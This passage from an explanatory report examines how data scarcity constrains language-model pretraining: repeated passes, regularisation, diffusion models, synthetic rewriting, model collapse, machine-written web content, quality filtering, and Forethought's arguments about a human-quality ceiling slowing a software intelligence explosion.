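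The formula for effective data cannot represent harm from repetition, because it lets the value of further passes fall to zero but never below. When fitting the formula, Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which repetition did harm.

Larger models overfit after fewer passes through the same text because they have more capacity to memorise it. Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters predicted new text best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after about four. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes for web pages stayed near four at every size they tried, up to 1.2 billion parameters.

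Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the harm with an extra term. They start from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to single-pass training, count repeated tokens as if they were new, and add a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N ÷ U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model. In a more detailed version, the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. Even the simple version fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula.

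Given 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice is a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes according to the newer one. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better. They attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, though these constants did not suit Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs.

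A few passes through the same text would do little harm to today's largest models, because they have so much text for their size. V4-Pro has about 21 tokens of training text per parameter. By a formula from Chai and Xiong that is close to the penalty above, four passes through that text would leave the model about 0.003 bits per byte worse than reading four times as much new text. That is less than half a percent of the 0.7 bits per byte that a strong model needs to encode ordinary prose.

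This is a long extrapolation, since the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, a design that may perform poorly when training text is repeated many times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained for 96 passes on a billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, which used 1 billion at a time, did worse than ordinary models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

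The effect of rereading also depends on the kind of text and the order of reading. In Chai and Xiong's tests of a small model, 16 passes through computer code left the error 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, but the same number through books did no harm. Repeating each portion of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the error by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole text each time.

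Whether close memorising is a fault depends on what the developer wants. It is the goal when a model is meant to store facts, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. The studies of repetition mostly measured how well models predict new text, so another pass through the same text could fix some rare facts in the parameters even if it barely improved those predictions.

### Training methods that save text

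Regularisation is any method that discourages overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each adjustment. A parameter then stays large only if many passages keep pushing it in the same direction, so the quirks of a single passage tend to fade.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, more passes over the text and more parameters both eventually stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After searching for better settings, they found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, every increase in size helped. The usual method would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match their largest model.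 They estimate that an infinitely large model would raise this figure to 2.3 times.

Kim and colleagues got even more out of the same text by training an ensemble, a group of models that each have a different random starting point and reading order, and averaging the models' predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times the text. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raises this to 5.2 times. The savings persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run, but a single small model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

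Their most striking figure is a 17.5-fold saving in training data on mathematical text. They took a finished model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens. But the single model used the original developers' settings. On the 4 billion tokens, using fewer examples per adjustment had by itself raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the saving comes from better tuning.

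Lovelace and colleagues confirmed that strong weight decay reduces overfitting. Multiplying the usual setting by ten reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%, though it made models slightly worse when they were trained on the text only once. Strong weight decay saved less text when compute was limited. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained this way on 250 million tokens still did worse than an ordinary one trained on 500 million, so the method reduced the text needed by less than half.

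Hiding part of the text helps a little more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice at every step, once intact and once with random tokens blanked out. Added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Wu and colleagues' method of switching off connections during training raised R* from 4.4 to 6.9 with half of them off. By their formula, 16 passes are then worth 7.1 times the unique text instead of 5.3, or about 1.4 times as much.

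### Diffusion models

An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model learns to predict the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps. The training program hides a random selection of tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Each pass over the same page hides different tokens, so the model has a different set of predictions to make.

Diffusion models can gain from far more passes than ordinary models can. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens and found an R* of about 500 for diffusion models, compared with about 31 for ordinary ones. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about 100 passes. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well with 500 million unique tokens as an ordinary one did with 1.5 billion.

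Later experiments indicate that much of this advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's error was clearly lower, at 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model scored 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, which is roughly a tie because the scoring method can only overstate a diffusion model's error. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also concludes that ordinary models can match diffusion models if their developers add weight decay and randomly switch off parts of the network during training.

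Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that hiding tokens from ordinary models did not help, but they kept the usual weight decay. Training an ordinary model to read the tokens in 16 different orders did help, bringing its performance close to the diffusion model's.

Diffusion also needs a lot of compute. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, the compute diffusion needed to overtake the ordinary method grew with the 2.174th power of the amount of text, so ten times the text required about 150 times the compute. For V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 50,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside the tested range, but diffusion looks more useful for small collections, such as medical records or text in a rare language, than for the web.

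### What the savings would mean for the web

The table gives each saving as a multiple of the text the comparison method would have needed. The savings overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total.

| Method | Text saved | Unique tokens | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1–2.3 times | 200 million | 1.4 billion |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75–5.2 times | 200 million | 1.4 billion |
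| Blanked-out tokens, added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 200–400 million | 1.4 billion |
| Half the connections off (Wu and colleagues) | 1.4 times | 0.5–2.6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Diffusion, against weakly regularised models (Ni and colleagues) | 3 times | 500 million | 1 billion |

All these experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of V4-Pro's training text. Kim and colleagues' trend lines suggest that their savings would stay about the same with more text, but they fitted those lines to results from only four amounts of text.

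If a fivefold saving held for the whole web, it would come on top of the ordinary repetition that Epoch AI has already counted. Public text would then run out a little under two years later if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, as they did until 2024, and about four years later if they grew at the recent pace of open models.

It would also take a great deal of compute. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a model for 33 trillion tokens would have about 230 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes, as they did, would take about 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 400 times the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra. That would achieve only the twofold saving, because a larger one requires an ensemble of several such models. A developer could choose a smaller model and save less text.

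### Children and language models

Children learn from far fewer words than any of these models. By their early teens, they have heard on the order of 100 million words, or about 125 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 250,000 times as many tokens.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. Entrants have done well on grammar. The first winning model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85% of the time, on a test where individual people score about 89%. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more compute generally scored higher, which fits the evidence that a model can learn more from a small text by training on it for longer.

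Understanding is much further behind. Xu and colleagues' best model, with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 100 million tokens of web text, got 39% of a set of easy school science questions right, where guessing would get 25%. It got 28% on reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese secondary-school pupils, where guessing would also get 25%. A teenager who has heard a similar number of words can usually follow a story and answer questions about it.

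Children learn a language without trillions of words, so that much text is not necessary for learning one. This does not prove that a program could do the same from text alone, because children also see, touch and move things, and can ask questions and get answers. Sight cannot be the whole explanation, since blind children also learn to speak fluently. Every child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years. No one knows how much of the difference between children and programs comes from that inheritance, from experience other than words, or from a better way of learning.

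Even a perfect learning method could not extract more information from a text than the text contains. At Hilbert and López's figure of 6.7 bits a word, 100 million words contain about 670 million bits, or 84 megabytes. A program that learned as well as a child might become fluent and sensible from that much text, but it would still have to read the parish history to find out when the parish bell cracked.

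## Can text written by models extend the supply?

Models can write text much faster than people can, and developers already train new models partly on the output of older ones. They produce most of this synthetic data by having a model rewrite existing documents. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, gives the example of a sentence saying that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. A model rewords the sentence and keeps all the facts. It can also turn a document into another form, such as a table or a list of questions and answers.

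A model can also invent textbooks and exercises without a source document. Microsoft's first Phi model, trained in 2023 on only about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material, could solve programming problems about as well as models ten times its size. A year later, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, which made up about 40% of the training mix. Tramel argues that this approach cannot supply trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model should know. Invented textbooks also leave out unusual subjects that the web already covers.

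A model's ordinary output can end up in the training data of later models. This often happens by accident, when crawlers collect web pages that people wrote with a chatbot.

### Why rewriting helps

Rewriting adds no facts about the world, but it can make the facts in a text easier for a model to learn and recall. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained a model on the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The model answered about 10% of the questions correctly when each person had a single biography, and about 97% when each had five that differed in wording and in the order of the facts.

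A model trained on only one biography per person learned to produce each fact as a continuation of the words before it, so it could recite the text but not answer questions about it. Training on several differently worded versions of each biography led the model to connect each fact directly with the person's name. Rewriting only some people's biographies also made facts about the others easier for the model to recall, so developers may not have to rewrite everything.

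Moonshot AI ran a similar test on real text while preparing Kimi K2. A model that read the original text ten times correctly answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions. A model that read ten different rewritings of the text, once each, correctly answered 28.9%.

Rewriting may help most with rare facts. Tramel cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same material in many forms such as timelines and concept maps, recalled rare facts as well as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is plausible because Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity estimates suggest that a small model can store far more facts than it learns from ordinary text.

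### Rewriting against rereading

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) measured how much rewriting adds when text is scarce. They gave each model a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training would require. Some models trained on this text repeatedly until they stopped improving. Others also trained on new versions of it, written by a model with about a billion parameters. Whenever progress stalled, Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting model further to produce text that the other model could learn something new from.

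They then worked out how much new text, read once, would have given the same average score on nine tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Original text | Value of rereading | Value of rewriting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
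| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

If the lowest ratio, 3.4, held for the whole web, public text would last about 1.4 years longer if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, or three years longer if they grew at the recent pace of open models. The ratio might not hold, because it fell as the models grew, and V4-Pro's training set is more than 8,000 times the largest amount of original text in these experiments.

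At the two larger sizes, models trained on rewritten text had higher average scores than models trained on the same number of tokens of entirely new text. But at all three sizes they did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Much of the rewritten text consisted of questions and answers, which may have been good practice for the other tests.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Before Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting model to stay faithful to its source, 57% of the question-and-answer texts it produced contained answers that were wrong or unsupported by the source. After training, about 96% of its output was faithful. A model that rewrites the parish history 25 times may still give the wrong year for the cracked bell in one version, although the other 24 should outweigh it.

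### What to rewrite, and how much

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. The team generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewritten and half original. They judged each mixture by the model's average score on 12 tests. DCLM, the best ordinary web collection, scored 13.8.

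The form of the rewritten text mattered most. The original web pages alone gave a score of 11.8. Turning them into mathematics problems raised the score to 15.3, and turning them into tables raised it to 14.8. Rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia raised it only to 13.1, which was worse than DCLM.

Using a larger model for the rewriting hardly helped. With the mathematics format, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.3 and one with 27 billion gave 14.8. A model with 270 million parameters was too small to rewrite well. This pattern held when Niklaus and colleagues trained models with up to 6.2 billion parameters on the rewritten text.

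Variety in the generated text mattered more than how well the model producing it followed instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 produced a complete problem and solution every time, but 115 of 1,000 outputs began with the same text. SmolLM2, a small open model, finished only 68% of its solutions, yet models trained on its more varied output performed better.

Rewriting can also make use of pages that developers usually discard. A mixture of good pages and rewritten poor ones scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone. Good pages rewritten in the same format scored higher, at 14.3. Epoch AI's forecast leaves out most of the web's text as too poor to use, so rewriting some of it could increase the supply.

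Niklaus and colleagues tried mixes containing from 10% to 90% synthetic text, and all of them beat DCLM. Mixes with 60 to 80% synthetic text did best, scoring 16.8. Synthetic text alone did worse than a mix of synthetic and original text in all four formats they compared, though the difference was tiny for mathematics problems. Synthetic text lacks the variety of ordinary writing, and models trained on it did worse on tests of common sense.

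Other researchers recommend a smaller share of synthetic text. Tramel cites a study of more than 1,000 models, which learned 5 to 10 times faster from a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text. Purely synthetic text was no better than ordinary web text, and invented textbooks made results worse when they were a large share of the mixture. The best proportion probably depends on the tests, since many of those used by Niklaus and colleagues reward skill at answering questions.

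Developers of released models have disclosed proportions in the same range. About 30% of the tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection are synthetic (1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion). The share may be about 45% for K2-Horizon, if its 22-trillion-token corpus includes all the synthetic text the team prepared.

### Rewriting every book

Models can rewrite text cheaply. Niklaus and colleagues produced a collection of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of H100 time, which would cost roughly $40,000 at the rental prices Tramel gives. Using the same amount of computing per token, Colossus 2 could write 100 versions of every book in the world, or 1,600 trillion tokens, in about a day and a half.

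Training on all those versions would also be feasible. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, like V4-Pro, it would take about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. However, the model would need enough total parameters to store what it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 1 bit per parameter when they see each fact 100 times in training. At that rate, the knowledge in the world's books could take up to 9 trillion parameters, three times as many as Kimi K3 has.

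The plan also depends on having the books. No amount of rewriting can recover a date from churchwardens' accounts that nobody has scanned.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's free output carries a different risk, which is that the text can degrade as each model learns from the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write new text. They trained a second model on that text instead of the original, a third on the second's output, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church building, the first model continued with more text about architecture, while the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

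Rare content disappears first. Suppose a model reproduces every fact exactly as often, on average, as it appeared in the training text. If a fact should appear m times in the new text, the chance that it does not appear at all is about

e⁻ᵐ

A fact expected to appear once in the generated text has a 37% chance of being missing from it. The next model cannot learn a fact that is missing from its training text, so the loss is permanent. The table shows this calculation over several generations.

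| Mentions in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Real models would lose rare facts faster because they do not reproduce frequencies perfectly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides chance omissions: a model may be unable to represent the text accurately, and training may not find the best values for its parameters.

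Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the training text in each generation with adding the new text to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error can never exceed the first model's error multiplied by

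1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

When model-written text is added to the existing training data, each new generation of text adds less error because it makes up a smaller share of the total. In experiments, small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

Researchers still disagree about whether models avoid collapse when synthetic data is added to real data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and other work arguing that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulating data and replacing it can have very different results, but accumulation prevents collapse only under certain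 mathematical conditions.

The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether adding more data keeps improving a model, and found that a small share of synthetic data can stop the improvement. Both can be right, because a model's error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. Both sides agree that training each new model only on earlier models' output is harmful and that a large share of real data helps.

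These results apply less to rewriting, because each version starts from a document that a person wrote. When Yu and Xiong sorted a sample of documents into eight groups by meaning, 99% of the trained model's rewrites stayed in the same group as their originals, compared with 42% for an untrained rewriting model. Even the trained model's output was slightly more predictable than human text, so repeatedly rewriting its output could still reduce variety.

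### Machine-written text on the web

The web resembles the case in which data accumulates, except that the human share is falling. Old pages stay online beside new ones, and Common Crawl has been saving copies since 2008. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes experiments in which each new model trains on all the earlier text, some new human text and a growing proportion of synthetic text.

Estimates of the machine-written share depend on what researchers count.

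| Study | What it counted | Machine-written or machine-edited share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
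| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

The two highest figures for the web as a whole come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Visokay and colleagues ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl saved between 2019 and 2026, and used pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the programs mistook human writing for a model's. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure for English pages, based on one of the same programs. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages the program flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues also estimated how many it missed. This difference probably explains much of the threefold gap, but the true share remains uncertain.

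The studies also differ on whether growth has slowed. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years. Both could be true, because the share of all pages keeps rising as new pages join older ones. At 8.1 points a year, machine-written or machine-edited pages would make up half the web in late 2029.

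So far, the damage to online text seems limited. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that text became less varied in meaning as the machine-written share rose, but they found no significant evidence that pages had become less accurate. People also choose which output to publish and often edit it, steps that the collapse experiments mostly left out.

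Developers can partly protect themselves. They still have the text from before 2022, although a model trained only on that would lack information about later events. For newer text, they can favour sites where machine-written pages are less common. Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 30% on .com sites, and at 12% on the best-connected sites, compared with 28% on the least connected. But favouring well-connected sites gives less weight to small local ones, where a page about a cracked parish bell is most likely to be.

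### A cap on new papers

The scholarly record is under similar pressure. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363.

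These figures do not show how many papers a model wrote. Boboris says AI tools are contributing to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier, so some of the extra papers may report real findings that would otherwise have taken longer. But volunteer moderators have to check them all, and September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. If weak papers get through, developers will have to filter a source they could once treat as reliably good.

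The cap did not reduce submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large research groups can get around it by having different co-authors submit.

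## Does quality set the limit, and can models go beyond the human record?

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, because much of it is spam, menus or copies of other pages. They call the rest high-quality text, but there is no generally accepted way to measure quality. As a working definition, Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better.

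In practice, this definition is circular. Developers judge a model by its scores on tests they have chosen, so the tests determine which text counts as good. Pages about school science are valuable if the tests contain school science questions. The parish history is nearly worthless by this measure because no standard test includes questions about church bells.

### Early filtering experiments

Many developers once believed that a good model needed carefully chosen sources such as books and technical papers. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested this with pages from Common Crawl. They kept the English pages, removed spam and repetitive text with simple rules, then removed duplicates. These steps removed nearly 90% of the documents but left 5 trillion tokens. The table shows how models with 3 billion parameters scored on six tests after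 training on 60 billion tokens of each kind of text.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| English web pages | 57.4% |
| The same pages after filtering | 58.2% |
| The same pages after filtering and removing duplicates | 59.8% |
| The Pile, a curated collection of books, papers, code and web pages | 57.9% |

The cleaned web pages beat The Pile even though Penedo and colleagues deliberately left out Wikipedia and other well-known good sources. The filtering rules did not always help and made one of the other web collections slightly worse, but removing duplicates improved all four other collections they tried.

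Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, ranked web text by how well an existing model predicted it. Their measure, perplexity, is

perplexity = e^(average error per token)

Marion and colleagues started with 7.6 billion tokens that had already passed ordinary filters, and ranked the text by perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A small model trained on only the middle half of the ranking predicted new web text slightly better than one trained on everything, with a perplexity 0.97% lower. Training on the middle 30% worked almost as well. Training on the most predictable text worked poorly, probably because so much of it was repetitive.

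Villalobos and colleagues used these two experiments to estimate that 10 to 40% of web text is usable. The 10% appears to come from a misreading. They say that ordinary filters cut Marion and colleagues' text to 20%, and that keeping half of this left 10%. But Marion and colleagues had taken a random fifth of the text to save computing power, so the 20% does not reflect quality. The supply of usable text may therefore be larger than Epoch AI's forecast assumes.

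### Teaching a program to recognise good text

Many developers now choose text with a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups. They collect a small set of text they trust and train the classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. They then keep the web pages with the highest scores. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page is

score = T ÷ (T + W)

where T is the probability of finding such a page in the trusted set and W the probability of finding it on the web. A page that is equally common in both scores 0.5. A page that is rare in the trusted set but ten times rarer on the web scores 0.91.

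Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this method's classifier was mainly useful for removing bad pages and did not necessarily select text like the trusted set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Stricter selection generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but with most trusted sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the trusted text itself.

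ARC-Easy scores were highest when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set, so the text that most improved scores was text similar to the test questions.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a less circular test of quality. If text is truly cleaner, training on it should improve a model's performance even on messy text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. Text selected by classifiers failed this test, which suggests that the classifiers sort pages largely by style or subject.

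### What strict filters throw away

Strict filtering leaves less text for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *Nemotron-CC* that models trained on two popular collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, got their high test scores through filtering that removed 90% of the data. NVIDIA built its open Nemotron-CC collection using several classifiers, looser rules and rewritten text. The collection has four times as many distinct tokens of original text as DCLM, and models trained on it match those trained on DCLM on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

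Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on MMLU, but only 0.5 points higher on average across ten tests. The apparent benefit of better text therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

Filters can also narrow the range of subjects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their 2-trillion-token collection with four others. They used one program to rate the pages for quality and sort them into 26 subjects, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each collection. The table converts their measure of variety into the number of equally common subjects that would give the same variety.

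| Collection | Quality rating | Equivalent number of subjects | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.61 | 13 | 44.3% |
| CuraWeb | 0.52 | 20 | 48.1% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.46 | 17 | 45.3% |
| DCLM | 0.45 | 20 | 46.3% |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.39 | 21 | 45.7% |

FineWeb-Edu had the highest quality rating but the lowest test score. Nearly half of its pages came from three subjects. Li and colleagues designed both CuraWeb and the rating system, so others need to confirm CuraWeb's lead. But the result for FineWeb-Edu shows that highly rated pages do not necessarily make a better training set.

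Some filtering rules remove useful pages by mistake. One common rule catches garbled text by discarding pages with too few letters, but it also discards pages full of equations. Li and colleagues used looser rules and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, where the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

Removing near-duplicates can destroy rare facts. Li and colleagues treat pages with the same layout but different details as duplicates, giving the example of tax-rate pages for different places, each of which contains a different rate. A website with one page for every parish could lose most of its pages this way, along with the dates of the parishes' cracked bells.

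### Is poor text useless?

With enough computing power, filtering training data may stop helping. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

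Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with all of it. Even new pages whose words had been shuffled could improve a large enough model, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Poor text may therefore take more computing to learn from but still be useful.

False statements are more harmful than messy ones, because a model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if its training data repeats the claim often. Mohri and colleagues looked for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects. In every subject, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, although most pages did neither.

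They estimate that the whole archive, at 240 trillion tokens, would beat a version filtered with Penedo and colleagues' rules once training compute reached about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is over 1,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in early 2031.

The estimate extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times as large. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, whereas Li and colleagues found that 78% of the documents in their Common Crawl data were exact copies of others. Mohri and colleagues doubt that duplicates would change their general conclusion, but developers would have little reason to use compute on so many copies.

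### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought separates three ways in which data can fall short, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality:** a developer has examples of a skill but needs better ones, such as expert solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** the data does not contain the knowledge or skill at all. For instance, it may include nothing about how to operate the machines in a factory.

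Filtering can raise average quality, but only by reducing the amount of data. It cannot add coverage, and it can reduce coverage by removing the only page on a subject.

Models tend to be best at tasks that the human record covers well. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes their success at programming to the 28 million public code repositories, which record more than a billion changes a year. The repositories hold earlier versions and discussions of mistakes as well as finished programs. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue writes that the areas where AI systems underperform almost always have limited web coverage.

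### The human-quality ceiling

So far, developers have improved their data mainly by bringing it closer to the best human work, filtering out bad pages and paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Forethought calls the best data that people can readily supply the "human-quality ceiling". To go above it, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, which takes more computing power and effort.

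Forethought considers how this would affect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and their improvements speed up further research, without needing many more chips. It expects the ceiling to slow progress and identifies a second obstacle, the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer design from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such body of writing would exist for it, so the system might be worse at research with its own invention than with the transformer.

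Forethought gives several reasons for expecting a slowdown and not a halt:

- It is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so people can already create exercises that train models beyond human ability.
- A model can think about a problem for a long time, and its developer can train a new model on the improved answer.
- Forecasts of an explosion assume that software will achieve the same results with less compute and less data, so they do not require ever more text.
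- If the ceiling makes every step harder by about the same proportion, each step can still be faster than the one before.

The last argument depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months without it.

| Advance | No handicap | Each takes 1.5 times as long | They take 2, 4 and 8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
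| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |

Progress still accelerates if the handicap stays constant, but not if it doubles at each advance. The handicap could grow if developers used up the problems that are easy to check and had to turn to harder ones. Forethought says that skills learned from checkable tasks still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. But it also notes that data in many areas has already come close to the ceiling, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

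The paradigm tax looks easier to pay, at least for the writing. A million tutorials of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost about $160 to generate at the rate in Niklaus and colleagues' rewriting experiment. A model a thousand times as expensive to run would raise that to $160,000, still trivial for an AI company. Finding out what to put in the tutorials is harder. People learned from experience when transformers fail, and an AI system would likewise have to experiment with its own invention.

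Forethought would be surprised if these obstacles made an explosion take more than twice as long. But it accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI learns to do AI research as well as people do. There is plenty of public computer code, but much less material showing how researchers choose a promising question. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI news site Transformer, gives more weight to the shortage and suggests that a slower race might be good.

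### Learning without human examples

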